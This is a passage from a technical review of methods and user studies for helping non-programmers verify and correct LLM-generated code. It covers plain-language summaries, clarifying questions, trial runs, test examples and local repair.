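The software first cuts the text into small units, each with one action, condition, formula or description of a function's inputs and outputs. It can do this reliably because it has the program's syntax tree. The request has no such structure, so an LLM divides it, copying the user's words verbatim. The model skips background remarks and splits any sentence that contains two requests. It also records which instructions depend on a condition, so that "show an error message" stays attached to "if the file is missing".

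Next, the system links the request to the text. For each unit of the request, it retrieves the three units of the text closest in meaning, and an LLM accepts or rejects each possible link after reading the surrounding lines. The model can then check a few lines at a time instead of comparing two long documents.

What it checks depends on the links:

- If part of the request has no link, the program may have left out a step.
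- If part of the text has no link, the program may do something the user never asked for. The model has to judge whether this is a mistake or a reasonable addition.
- If two units are linked, the program may still carry out the wrong operation or use the wrong value. A request to "combine" two scores, for instance, might have become their average.
- If the request leaves a choice open, or the answer depends on the customs of a field, the system asks the user to decide.

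The model also compares the order of steps and the conditions on them across each function. When a step calls a library function, the system retrieves that function's documentation and three similar functions. If these suggest several plausible behaviours and the request doesn't specify one, the user gets a question about that too.

#### The commission question

Take the earlier program that answers "Which funds spend more than 1% of their net assets on commission?", and suppose the office worker had added "Show each fund's adviser too." The table shows the published procedure applied by hand, so the real system might divide the text or word the questions differently.

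| Part of the request | Linked part of the text | Suspected problem | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| "more than 1%" | If ratio >= 0.01, append (fund.name, ratio) to results | Wrong operation | The program includes funds at exactly 1%. Should it? |
| "Show each fund's adviser too" | None | Missing step | The program doesn't show advisers. Should it? |
| None | If fund.net_assets is missing, skip to the next fund | Extra step | The program leaves out funds with no net assets figure. Is that right? |
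| None | Return the first 10 items of results | Extra step | The program shows at most ten funds. Do you want all of them? |
| None | Sort results by ratio from highest to lowest | Extra step, probably harmless | None |

Each question appears beside the line it concerns, with the relevant words from the request. The office worker can accept the suggested change, keep the text as it is, or write a comment.

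The adviser question is the most valuable of the four, because readers often miss an absent step and a highlight can't mark a line that doesn't exist. The software finds the gap by starting from the request, so it can catch a missing step only if the request mentions it. If the worker had wanted the advisers but forgotten to mention them, the software would have had nothing to link and wouldn't have produced the question.

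### The score with a simulated user

Yuan and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 general programming tasks, and on QuantCodeEval, which asks a model to turn 30 finance papers into working code. They measured pass@1, the share of tasks for which a single generated program passes all the benchmark's tests, which ranged from 28.7% to 73.2% for the original programs and from 65.4% to 93.5% after review and repair. The lowest scores before and after repair may come from different combinations of model and benchmark, as may the highest, so the ranges don't show how much any one combination improved.

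The reviewer in these tests was an LLM with access to the benchmark's reference solution. It could answer the system's questions and correct the highlighted lines, but it couldn't report other errors, so the result is a useful test of the system's questions. It is much less informative about human reviewers, because the LLM always had the right answer. An office worker who reads "The program leaves out funds with no net assets figure" may not yet know whether they want those funds included.

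The researchers also removed parts of the system and repeated the test on the 148 tasks of BigCodeBench-Hard. The table gives the resulting pass@1 in per cent.

| Version | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 91.9 | 66.2 |
| Without the collection of function documentation | 85.1 | 58.8 |
| Without links between request and text | 72.3 | 58.8 |

The links account for about 29 of the 148 tasks with GPT-5.4, but only 11 with DeepSeek. The GPT-5.4 result is strong evidence that a narrow comparison works better than a broad one. Both models did worse without the function documentation, so even a system that asks people what they intend depends on good descriptions of the library.

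### Eight people

Yuan and colleagues recruited ten people, used two to refine the procedure and kept eight for the main study. Of those eight, four were professional programmers and four had little programming experience. Each person worked on eight tasks, using each of four review methods twice. Each combination of task and method was tried by one person from each group, so each method had 16 attempts, eight of them by people with little experience.

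The pass rate with verifiable literate programming was between the simulated results for the two models. Participants rated it highest of the four for finding problems, understanding the code and feeling confident in it. It slowed them down noticeably on short tasks, but on longer programs its balance of accuracy and time was close to the best available.

These results are encouraging, but they come from only eight people. Yuan and colleagues discuss the results for all eight together, so the study doesn't establish how well the method works for people who can't program. The study also included only tasks that the original code had failed, so it can't show how often a misleading question would lead someone to break a correct program.

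To check whether the simulated user behaved like a person, three judges rated its answers and the participants' answers from 0 to 2 for correctness. On a scale where 1 means identical ratings, the simulated user's answers scored 0.69 against the participants', and the participants' scored 0.72 against one another. The simulated user was therefore about as typical as any individual participant, partly because the participants differed so much. The score doesn't measure whether the people or the model gave better answers.

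### When there are too many questions

The number of questions varied enormously.

| | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per BigCodeBench task | 8.79 | 2.87 |
| Share that led to a change | 66.3% | 64.1% |
| Questions per finance task | 86.07 | 11.63 |
| Share that led to a change | 55.2% | 55.1% |

Nine questions are manageable, but 86 are too many for someone who wants an answer the same afternoon. At 30 seconds each, they would take 43 minutes, and about 39 of them would change nothing. GPT-5.4 generated roughly one question for every four lines of the finance programs, which is close to having the user read the whole text.

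DeepSeek's users avoided most of that work, but probably because the model missed things. It asked far fewer questions and a similar share of them led to a change, so on a finance task it found about 6 necessary changes, compared with about 48 for GPT-5.4. The comparison is rough because the two models wrote different programs. Yuan and colleagues suggest adjusting the detection prompt for each model.

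Some of the changes may also not have corrected bugs. The simulated user could compare the program with a reference solution, and may have made changes that brought the program closer to that solution without affecting any test. The share of worthwhile questions could be lower for a person with no reference solution.

Some unnecessary questions are probably unavoidable. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) found that models frequently judge that correct code violates its requirements, and do so more often when the prompt also asks for an explanation and a correction. A system needs that explanation and correction to offer the user a specific question and a suggested fix.

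### Asking before there is any code

The user could instead answer questions earlier and avoid reading about the program at all. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) checks whether a request is ambiguous by having an LLM write several programs for it, running them all on generated test inputs and comparing the outputs. If the outputs agree, the system treats the request as clear and delivers one of the programs. If they differ, it takes one program from each group with matching outputs, and the model uses these to work out what in the request allowed the different readings. It then asks the user about it, adds the answers to the request and writes a new program.

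One request was to "write a function to sort a list of elements". Some programs would sort upwards and others downwards, so ClarifyGPT asked the user which they wanted. An older tool, GPT-Engineer, asks questions about every request, even clear ones. It asked five questions about this one, including which programming language to use, although the request already contained a line of Python.

ClarifyGPT flagged 140 of 427 short Python problems as ambiguous and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. When people answered the questions, GPT-4's pass@1 on the full set rose from 70.96% to 80.80%. All ten people had at least three years' experience of Python and could see the benchmark's test cases with the expected outputs. Much like the simulated user with the reference solution, they were relaying a known answer, so the study shows that good answers help but doesn't show that ordinary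 users can supply them.

Comparing programs' outputs has an advantage over looking at token probabilities, because two programs that differ only in variable names give the same output. It would probably catch the ambiguity in the office worker's "more than 1%" if some of the programs included funds at exactly 1% and the test data contained such a fund. But if every program returned only the latest filing, the outputs would agree and the worker wouldn't learn that the year was a choice.

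The method also requires running every candidate program. Mu and colleagues warn that it doesn't suit programs that take files as input or return no value. Many office workflows do one or the other, and running five programs to compare them isn't safe if each one emails clients.

On BigCodeBench, verifiable literate programming beat ClarifyGPT with both models. That may be because ClarifyGPT asks its questions too early to catch mistakes in the final code, although verifiable literate programming also generally asked more questions per line.

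### A comment on every statement

In *Enhancing Code Generation via Bidirectional Comment-Level Mutual Grounding*, Di and Zhang (2025) let the reader decide entirely on their own what to question. Their system, PInG, puts a plain-language comment above each statement of a program. A user who sees a wrong comment rewrites it, and a model regenerates the code from that point on.

In their example, a program should add up a number's binary digits (ones and zeros), but it adds up the decimal digits instead. The comment on the faulty line is "Convert N to a string". The user changes it to "Convert N to a binary, and remove its prefix '0b'", and the model writes the correct code. A programmer will find this quicker than looking up the functions. To make the same edit, someone who can't program would have to know that the "string" here holds decimal digits and that Python puts "0b" in front of binary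 numbers.

Twelve people tried PInG, all with at least a year of Python experience. Ten solved their task with PInG and eight with GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant, and they took 10.5% less time on average with PInG. The two least experienced people were slightly slower with PInG, at 17.8 minutes compared with 17.5 with Copilot. Di and Zhang suggest that novices may struggle with comments about complicated logic, but acknowledge that with only two people, the difference could be due to chance.

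The comments were not always reliable. In a sample of 385, 72% were fully correct, 12% left something out and 16% contained wrong information. A small, now dated model wrote them, and a current one would do better. But when a comment looks wrong, someone who can't read the code can't tell whether the error is in the code or the comment.

Di and Zhang also worry that commenting on every statement could make a complicated program look overwhelming. They propose hiding comments until the user wants them and highlighting the places where the model is uncertain, which would make PInG more like the system by Yuan and colleagues. That system scored higher than PInG with both models in the simulated tests on BigCodeBench. The comparison may be a little unfair to PInG, because the simulated user resembled real people less closely when it edited comments (0.64, compared with 0.87 between people).

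### What happens to the lines nobody marks

Pointing readers to some lines draws their attention away from others. Verifiable literate programming does this deliberately by folding the text into blocks and opening the ones with questions. If the detector misses an error, the user may never see the line that contains it.

A rough calculation from the averages published by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggests that highlighting likely edits made people change the marked tokens more often and had no effect on the rest. People left 87.1% of the unmarked tokens unchanged when there were highlights, and 79.3% of all tokens unchanged when there were none. This difference does not confirm the danger, because the second figure includes the tokens that most needed changing. Without those tokens, the share left unchanged was about 87% with or without highlights.

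The same study found weaker signs that people neglect unmarked code. One participant said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted." People who made one particular mistake also submitted their work sooner with these highlights than without any (6.8 minutes compared with 7.5), a result the researchers call inconclusive. All of these participants could read and test the whole program. A layperson has only the plain-language text, and is less likely to come across an unmarked error if most of that text is folded away.

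Yuan and colleagues did not compare their text with and without the questions, so the size of this risk for their system is unknown. A designer could reduce it by always opening the lines that pay, send or delete something, whether or not the detector flags them. A missed error does the most harm in these lines, and opening them adds little reading because a typical workflow has few of them.

### Errors with nothing to compare

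Some errors create no mismatch between the request and the summary. In FlowMind's example, a detector that also took "February" for a month would have linked it to "the specified month" in the summary and flagged nothing.

The detector may also lack relevant information. The description of FlowMind's `get_report` function doesn't mention that the function accepts approximate names, so a system that relies on such descriptions would have no basis for asking about that.

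In the finance tasks, Yuan and colleagues found that some of the remaining failures required specialist knowledge. One example is look-ahead bias, where a simulated trading strategy uses information that was not yet available, such as buying in the morning based on that evening's closing price. Both steps may match the paper's wording. An experienced trader might notice the problem in the text, but only by reading lines that the system had not marked.

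Models also overlook unusual cases. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) asked 14 models whether programs satisfied precise technical conditions. The models wrongly approved a program 1,069 times and wrongly reported a fault only 148 times. In 44% of the wrong approvals, they had failed to consider the input or path that caused the violation. Jin and Chen found the opposite tendency. Because the direction of the error depends on the kind of fault and the wording of the prompt, a detector can't be corrected simply by making it stricter or more lenient.

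For database queries, the data can supply evidence that the text lacks. In *SQLENS*, Gong, Lei and colleagues (2025) describe a question about how many women had opened accounts at a bank's Jesenik branch. The generated query looked for clients whose gender was "Female", but the database records women as "F". A plain-language version of that condition would match the request exactly. The query had other faults, including how it wrote the branch's name, and it returned 0 instead of the correct 26.

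SQLENS combines nine checks for signs of an error, such as a condition that matches no records, with five checks based on an LLM's judgement. In a set of queries generated with a basic prompt, SQLENS caught about 49% of the wrong ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught about 10% when the researchers simply asked it whether each query was right. In both cases, roughly four in ten of the queries flagged as wrong were actually correct. Gong, Lei and colleagues did not test whether users could understand the warnings.

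## Showing results and running checks alongside the text

A program's result can reveal a fault that its description doesn't show. The faulty query about the Jesenik branch might have looked fine in plain language, but anyone who knew the branch would have doubted its answer of 0.

Even an accurate description can fit programs that behave differently. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. One program keeps a single copy of each number, so 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 becomes 1, 2, 3, 4. Another drops every number that occurs more than once, which leaves 1, 3, 4. "Removes duplicates" is a fair summary of both programs, but a single example is enough to tell them apart. The chief marketing officer in Virk and Liu's survey, who objected to trusting an explanation without data, was asking for this kind of evidence.

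### Trial runs and lists of effects

The most direct check is to run the program where it can't do lasting damage, such as on a copy of the data, and show the user what changed. For the 1983 command to delete parts whose status is between 10 and 20, a list of the rows due for deletion would show whether the command included parts at exactly 10 and 20. For a workflow that emails clients, the list could show the recipients and the drafts. Even a count helps, because someone who meant to email 12 clients will stop if the number is 1,200.

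Running the program on a small sample is quicker, but the sample may not include the records that cause errors. If every fund in the sample has only one filing, the program will calculate the right ratios even if it mishandles funds with several filings.

A trial run is most useful when a program's effect depends on something outside its text. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a command meant to delete a software project's temporary files and rebuild the project. The command follows instructions stored in the folder where it runs, so in one folder it deletes only files it can recreate, while in another it deletes the source code. Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated environment and records changes to files and attempts to connect to the internet. An LLM reads this record and decides whether to keep the result or restore the earlier state.

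The researchers compared these observed effects with effects that an LLM predicted from the command and the files it used. They tested both on 102 dangerous tasks and 102 harmless ones with the same requests and commands. Predictions were no worse at preventing damage, which occurred in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 7.8% with observed effects. But with predictions, the LLM blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks, compared with 1.0% with observed effects. A person who got that many false alarms would probably stop taking them seriously.

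A prediction can look just like a real preview on screen. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) describes a web agent that predicts the page behind a "Purchase" button without interacting with the live site. In *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code* (2026), a model simulates a program on an input it chooses, without running the code. Such simulations may help a model improve its plan, but the user needs to know that nothing has run and that the result may be invented.

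Some actions can't be rehearsed in full. A trial run can show the amount and recipient of a payment, but not whether the bank will accept it. Caper's test environment has no internet access, so it can record an attempt to contact a server but not the server's real reply. If later steps depend on that reply, someone has to supply a substitute, and how realistic the rest of the trial is depends on how closely the substitute matches a real reply.

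The real run may also differ from the trial if the data changes in between or the program depends on the time of day. Caper avoids this by keeping the result of the trial run instead of running the command again. YoloFS, the system in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), similarly holds back an agent's changes to files until the user has reviewed them. This works for files and database records but not for emails, because the only way to find out what happens when an email arrives is to send it.

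### Helper columns and selected rows

After a trial run, the user still has to find any wrong results. *ColDeco* (Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues, 2023) presents an Excel add-in that helps with this. It combines a rule-based description of the generated code, in the style of grounded abstraction matching, with two ways of inspecting the results.

In one example, an analyst has a table of eleven people and asks for a column of initials. According to the description, the program takes the first character of the first, middle and last names. That sounds right, but the program leaves the initials blank for the two people who have no middle name.

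ColDeco draws attention to them with summary rows. It labels the values in each row with simple facts, such as whether a value is empty, an error, true or positive. It then groups rows with the same labels and shows one row from each group, with the group's size. Here, one group contains nine people with initials and the other contains two without.

To find the cause, the analyst can split the calculation into helper columns, starting with one for the first two initials combined and another for the last initial. The combined column is blank for the two people. Splitting it again shows that the program fails when it looks for the first letter of a missing middle name, and that this failure removes the other initials.

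The labels are too coarse to separate every kind of case. Suppose the office worker wants only funds that spend more than 1% on commission, but the program also includes those at exactly 1%. A fund at 1% and a fund at 3% both pass the program's test, so they could easily end up in the same group. If ColDeco showed only the fund at 3%, the worker would see nothing wrong.

#### What 24 spreadsheet users found

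Ferdowsi and colleagues gave 24 people four generated programs to judge, with up to seven minutes for each. Participants had helper columns for only two of the four. Two of the programs were correct, and the other two were more complicated and gave wrong results in a few rows.

Participants judged the correct programs accurately 43 times out of 48. With the faulty programs, they were right only 20 times out of 48, wrong 12 times, and ran out of time 16 times. The researchers blame the time limit for the weaker result and tentatively conclude that people can diagnose generated code with these tools. The timeouts support that explanation but don't account for the 12 wrong judgements.

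Helper columns brought no significant improvement. On one faulty program, 2 of the 12 people with helper columns judged it correctly, compared with 7 of the 12 without them, although chance could explain the gap. That program was a chain of conditions with the fault in the last one, and people had to split the calculation four times to reach it. Participants still rated the values in the helper columns 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness.

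They rated summary rows slightly higher still, at 4.6, but tended to rank them below the other two features. Several didn't understand what distinguished the groups, and one said, "I still don't know what it means." Some asked for an explanation of each group. A label such as "no middle name" might be enough.

No one in the study worked with the description alone, so the results don't show how much the extra features add. They also provide little evidence about non-programmers, because 18 of the 24 participants had at least moderate programming experience.

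### Workflow diagrams

A diagram can show the structure of a whole workflow, much as helper columns do for one calculation. Each box is a step, and lines show which steps use its result. *Flowco* (Freund, Simon and Jun, 2025) presents a tool of this kind for data analysis, with an LLM to help people with limited programming experience. *DataFlow-Harness* (2026) combines a diagram with a chat. Users can inspect the changes an agent proposes, adjust settings or reconnect steps, and the agent then continues from the edited version.

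Diagrams make it easy to see the order of steps and to spot a step whose result is never used. But a box labelled "Filter funds" doesn't show whether the filter includes funds at exactly 1%, so the reader still needs the text or a result from that step. The study interface in *Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong* (2026) is for ComfyUI, a visual editor for AI image workflows. It shows the diagram alongside what the workflow should do and what happened when it ran. One version adds an automatic report, and selecting a step in the report centres the diagram on that step.

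Virk and Liu suggest that diagrams may suit non-technical people better than text, but they tested only text. They also point out that some procedures are hard to draw, such as a search for the best combination of prices and advertising.

### Accepting or rejecting examples

ColDeco's users have to look for mistakes themselves. TiCoder, a system from Microsoft Research and two universities, instead picks an example and asks whether the result is right. As Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, explain, it works in four steps:

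1. An LLM writes several candidate programs and a set of tests, each with an input and an expected output.
2. The system runs every test on every program.
3. It shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly. The user replies that the output is right or wrong, or that the input makes no sense.
4. It discards the programs that conflict with the answer, and can then ask about another test.

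To score a test, the system counts how many programs pass and how many fail, then divides the smaller number by the larger. With five programs, a test that two pass and three fail scores 2/3. A test that all five pass scores 0, because accepting it wouldn't eliminate any of them.

For the commission request, the example could be a short table in which one fund spends exactly 1% and the answer includes that fund. An office worker who rejects it has established that "more than 1%" excludes exactly 1%, without reading a description of the program. Neither TiCoder nor ClarifyGPT, which uses written questions instead, detects a choice that is the same in every candidate program.

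#### Fifteen programmers

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 people who knew Python. Lahiri, one of the researchers, later called them professional developers, but nine came from academia. Each person did three tasks, using a different version of the tool for each. In every task, participants had to identify the only correct program among five candidates.

| Version | Correct choices | Average time | Mental workload (0–100) |
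|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 40% | 328 seconds | 45.5 |
| Accept or reject two tests | 84% | 284 seconds | 28.0 |
| Supply the output for two tests | 64% | 254 seconds | 29.5 |

Accepting or rejecting tests produced a statistically significant improvement in accuracy over having no tests, but supplying the output did not. Both significantly reduced workload, but the differences in time could be due to chance.

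One task shows why supplying an output is harder. The program had to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0, and the test used the list 1, 2, 4, 6. Everyone who saw the answer 0 correctly accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. The researchers warn that people might also have accepted 3 if TiCoder had shown it. But on another task, everyone correctly rejected the two wrong outputs they saw.

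If a user answers incorrectly, the system discards every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential that users can skip a test. Users need to judge each test carefully because the model's tests are often wrong. In *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), the first paper on TiCoder, the first test shown matched the intended behaviour for only 61% of problems in one benchmark and 73% in another.

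The 84% doesn't apply to people who can't read code. After answering the tests, participants still had to choose from the remaining programs, usually three or four, which they could read and run. For a layperson, the system would have to make that choice. The researchers measured how well it might choose, using GPT-4-32k on 427 short Python problems. The top-ranked program was correct for 67.1% of problems before any questions, 81.6% after one question and 83.7% after five. These figures are an upper limit because the answers came from the benchmark's reference solutions.

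Each answer also covers only one case. An office worker could approve ten small tables of funds and never learn that the program returns at most ten results, because no table had more than ten qualifying funds. In simulated tests on general programming tasks, TiCoder solved fewer problems than the text-based system by Yuan and colleagues, which can ask users directly about a limit like that.

### Checking a statement against many inputs

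If the worker can state a general rule, software can search for cases that break it. In bounded model checking, a tool treats the program's inputs as unknowns and explores every path the program could take, up to a set limit. If it finds an input that breaks the rule, it returns that input.

Suppose the worker approves this statement about the commission program: "Every fund with a ratio above 1% appears in the answer." For simplicity, assume that every fund has figures for both amounts and that its net assets are above zero.

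With one fund, the program has two paths. If the ratio is at least 0.01, it keeps the fund, so the statement holds. If the ratio is below 0.01, it drops the fund. The statement could fail on this second path only if the ratio were both below and above 0.01, which is impossible. The checker has covered every possible pair of amounts for one fund, while an ordinary test would cover only one pair.

The same reasoning works for lists of up to ten funds. With eleven funds that all have ratios above 1%, the program drops the one with the lowest ratio, and the checker can return that list as a counterexample. A checker limited to ten funds would have reported no errors. The assumption about net assets also prevents the checker from detecting that the program crashes when net assets are zero.

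Yuan and colleagues' system uses a tool called CrossHair to look for inputs that violate the conditions the user has approved. If CrossHair finds one, the LLM receives the input and the broken condition and tries to repair the program. An LLM also judges whether the program uses library functions correctly, but this gives no comparable guarantee. Yuan and colleagues didn't test the system without CrossHair, so its contribution to the results is unknown.

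Passing the check doesn't show that the condition is what the user wanted, and even experts can overlook that a condition is incomplete. Lahiri describes a condition that expert reviewers had rated as strong, for the task of finding the items that two lists have in common. It required every item in the answer to appear in both lists, without repeats, so an empty answer satisfied it. An automated test of the condition exposed the problem. A system for laypeople could show them an absurd answer that satisfies their condition and ask whether they would accept it.

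*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes Astrogator, a system that has the user confirm the whole task in a restricted language close to English. It then checks programs written in Ansible, a language for configuring many computers at once, against the confirmed text. One faulty program in the study was supposed to replace a setting called "key" but could also overwrite one called "keys", an error that a summary could easily miss. On 21 tasks, Astrogator confirmed 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. These figures measure how well it compares code with the confirmed text. If the user confirms the wrong text, a program that matches it will also be wrong.

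### Matching the check to the error

These studies don't break down their results by type of error, so the assignments below are inferences from how each check works.

| Type of error | Example | Check best placed to find it | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread term | Treats "February" in a fund's name as a month | Summary that includes the actual names and values | A term the reader doesn't know |
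| Underspecified choice | Includes funds at exactly 1% | Example to accept or reject | A choice that all candidate programs make the same way |
| Value that doesn't match the data | Searches for "Female" when the data contains "F" | Trial run on real data | A wrong result that looks plausible |
| Wrong calculation | Divides total purchases by net assets | Intermediate results | A column with a misleading name |
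| Missing step | Doesn't check for duplicate invoices | List of planned payments | A step that leaves no visible trace |
| Failure on unusual records | Leaves initials blank if there is no middle name | Summary rows | Cases absent from the user's data |
| Broken general rule | Drops the eleventh qualifying fund | Bounded model checking of an approved statement | Inputs beyond the limit and rules nobody stated |
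| Misused library function | Alters the original data | Comparison of a copy before and after a trial run | Effects that occur only with other inputs |
| Unsuitable method | Ignores the delay between advertising and sales | Reader who knows the subject | Flaws the reader can't recognise from the description |
| Unwanted outside effect | Emails the wrong clients | List of recipients and drafts before sending | Whatever happens after sending |

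## How a correction changes the program

A reader who finds a mistake in the program describes it in a sentence, and a model or a set of rules turns that sentence into new code. The reader then has to check whether the new code does what they asked.

### What the model receives

To act on a correction such as "Address is wrong. I want the name of the locations," a model also needs the original question, the faulty query, and a list of the tables and columns in the database. Elgohary, Hosseini and Awadallah (2020) defined the task this way in *Speak to your Parser* and collected 9,314 such corrections in a data set called SPLASH.

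Ten annotators who didn't know SQL wrote the original corrections, and others paraphrased them. The annotators read a step-by-step description of each query, generated from templates, and explained in about 15 words how to fix the query. In a sample of 200 corrections, 81.5% described the whole repair, 13.5% described part of it, and 5% only rephrased the question. But the annotators knew from the instructions that the steps contained a mistake. The researchers also screened them more carefully than most offices could screen reviewers, dropping people whose work was inaccurate and having that work redone.

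The models of 2020 made poor use of the corrections, and the best one repaired 25.16% of the queries. When the researchers shuffled the corrections so that each query came with a comment about a different one, the rate fell to 5.6%, which shows that the model was using what people had written. Another model, given the question and the correction but not the faulty query, repaired 13.72%. Elgohary and colleagues put human performance at 81.5%, but that is the share of corrections that were complete, and they didn't ask anyone to repair the queries by hand.

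They also found that over 78% of the faulty queries were within three small edits of the correct one. This is the main argument for local repair, which changes only the part of the program that a correction concerns. If most of a query is already right, rewriting all of it gives the model many chances to introduce new errors.

### Replacing one clause

When a user corrects a query with a free-form comment, the software has to work out which part of the query the user means and what should replace it. STEPS (Tian and colleagues) makes finding the right part much easier by letting users edit the description itself. Each numbered step corresponds to one clause of the query, so an edit to step 2 identifies the clause to change.

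Suppose step 2 is "Keep the records where the net assets is greater than 1000000" and the office worker changes the number to 5000000. STEPS compares the old and new sentences, detects the changed value, and makes the same change in the SQL. It uses direct rules, without a language model, for three kinds of edit: replacing a column, table or value; adding a column to the result; and removing a column.

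For other edits, STEPS uses a small model, trained on about 83,000 pairs of clauses and descriptions, to write a new clause for the edited step. In testing, the model got 90.6% of clauses exactly right. Software then reassembles the query, using three more rules to prevent grammatical errors. It joins any table that a new clause mentions, merges conditions that belong together, and keeps only the first of several sorting or grouping clauses. The last rule could discard a correction that adds a second sorting step.

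With a simulated user, STEPS raised the accuracy of one query-writing model from 57.6% to 97.9%. NL-EDIT, a later system from Elgohary's group that turns a free-form comment into a list of edits, reached 66.6% with the same model. The simulated user had the correct query and found every error. It produced its corrections by running the correct clauses through STEPS's translation rules and then a paraphrasing tool, so the text closely resembled what the small model was trained on. Tian and colleagues present the STEPS result as an upper bound.

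In a user study, 24 people tried STEPS. Ten had never used SQL, ten knew the basics and four were fluent. Each person used STEPS and two other tools, MISP and DIY, with eight tasks and ten minutes for each tool. In MISP, users answer yes-or-no questions about which columns belong in the query, and in DIY they choose alternatives from drop-down menus.

| Tool | Tasks completed | Completed correctly | Accuracy of completed tasks | Tasks skipped |
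|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISP | 3.0 | 1.7 | 57% | 1.4 |
| DIY | 5.4 | 3.5 | 68% | 0.8 |
| STEPS | 6.7 | 5.7 | 86% | 0.3 |

The differences are large and statistically significant, and people new to SQL did about as well as the others. Even so, about one in seven queries that people finished with STEPS was wrong.

The study doesn't show how much of the gain came from local repair, because STEPS also gave people a plain-language explanation. Of the 24 participants, 14 said queries were hard to understand with MISP or DIY. A fairer test of local repair would compare STEPS with a version that keeps the explanation but regenerates the whole query after each edit.

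#### Where local repair can fail

SQL suits local repair because its clauses are fairly separate. In Python, one line often depends on another. Take the earlier program that lists funds with high commission costs, and suppose the office worker asks it to show each fund's adviser too. A local repair might change only the line that stores the results:

```python
results.append((fund.name, fund.adviser, ratio))
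```

The change looks right but breaks a later step. The program sorts the results by `item[1]`, the second item in each entry, which used to be the ratio and is now the adviser. It would return the first ten funds in reverse alphabetical order by adviser, so a fund with very high costs could be left out because its adviser's name begins with A.

A model that rewrites the whole program might account for the connection, but it could also change parts that nobody complained about. *ACTS-SQL* (2026) describes a compromise for database queries. The model receives the whole query and is told to edit it as little as possible, relying only on the evidence collected so far. Software runs the new query, and a controlling model accepts it, triggers more work or returns to an earlier point. This is more flexible than STEPS, but the model can still make large changes despite its instructions.

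### Making the summary again

After a correction, the old summary describes a program that no longer exists. Updating only the line that the user corrected isn't enough either. In the example, the summary would gain a mention of the adviser but still promise to sort "by ratio". The system has to produce a new summary from the whole of the new code, and then show the user what changed:

```text
- If ratio >= 0.01, append (fund.name, ratio) to results.
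+ If ratio >= 0.01, append (fund.name, fund.adviser, ratio) to results.
- Sort results by ratio from highest to lowest.
+ Sort results by adviser from Z to A.
```

(This comparison is a hand-written illustration.) The office worker asked for the first change and would have good reason to object to the second.

People can miss what a revision changed if they don't see the two versions compared. Some users of IntelliExplain didn't notice small changes in its explanations and then gave wrong corrections, so Yan and colleagues recommend highlighting the differences between versions.

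Highlighting works best if the wording changes only when the program does. A fixed translator meets this condition because it always produces the same text from the same code. A model that writes freely may reword an unchanged step, and the user then has to work out which differences matter. NaturalEdit reduces this problem by giving the model the previous summary and asking for minimal changes.

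NaturalEdit also shows the user a proposed change before editing the code. The user types an instruction, and the system proposes an edit to the summary, with additions in green and deletions in red. After the user accepts or adjusts the edit, the model changes the code, writes an updated summary, and displays the differences in both. The user can undo individual lines.

Making a correction through the summary seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Tang and colleagues compared this method with giving the instruction directly to GPT-4.1, using 299 Python editing tasks and six styles of summary. With the summary, the share of programs that passed their tests was 1.92 percentage points lower on average and 8.98 points lower at worst. When the instructions were short and vague, it was 0.48 points higher. This is encouraging because office workers are likely to give instructions like these.

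More detail made the main change harder to find. Two experts rated how clearly each comparison of summaries showed the main change, and the longest, most detailed paragraphs scored lowest, at 3.75 out of 5, because the change was hard to see among small edits scattered through the text.

### Twenty beginners and GPT-3.5

Yan and colleagues followed the process from the user's objection to the repaired program in two studies with ten undergraduates each. Eighteen of the 20 students had no SQL experience, and 19 had taken an introductory Python course. The 20 tasks were ten database questions and ten Python exercises that GPT-3.5 had first got wrong, and each student had five minutes per task.

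The first group talked to GPT-3.5 in an ordinary chat. The second group used IntelliExplain, which showed a plain-language explanation of the code, asked for feedback, and gave the model the code, the explanation and the feedback. The table shows how often the students got a correct program and how long they took.

| | Ordinary chat | IntelliExplain |
|---|---|---|
| Database questions solved | 10.33% | 21.86% |
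| Python exercises solved | 26.44% | 51.75% |
| Average time per database question | 148 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Average time per Python exercise | 181 seconds | 153 seconds |

Success roughly doubled, but the explanation may not account for all of the improvement. IntelliExplain also ran each program and displayed the result, which the ordinary chat did not. The Python exercises came with test cases and expected answers, so students could see at once when a program had failed. Seven of the ten students said they looked at these results first and turned to the explanation when something was wrong. The database questions had no expected answers, and all ten said they relied on the explanation for these, except once, when a student noticed a suspicious result.

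The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The published p-values for success, 0.042 for SQL and 0.021 for Python, appear to come from one-sided tests, which assume in advance that the new system can only help. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.085 and 0.04, so only the Python result would remain below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

#### What the students wrote

Most feedback to IntelliExplain was an instruction to change something. After reading about the faulty factorial program, for example, one student told the model to divide one factorial by the other before taking the last digit. Others rephrased the original question, and some wrote out a whole procedure for the model to follow.

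| Feedback to IntelliExplain | Share of feedback (SQL / Python) | Accurate (SQL / Python) | Program repaired when accurate (SQL / Python) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to change something | 57% / 71% | 62% / 75% | 81% / 89% |
| Rephrased question | 39% / 2% | 41% / 50% | 57% / 100% |
| Whole procedure | 3% / 27% | 0% / 36% | – / 50% |

(The 100% seems to rest on a single case.)

Instructions worked best because they pointed to the error. When students only rephrased the question, the model had to find the error itself. Students who wrote out a whole procedure were in effect writing the program themselves, and they often got it wrong.

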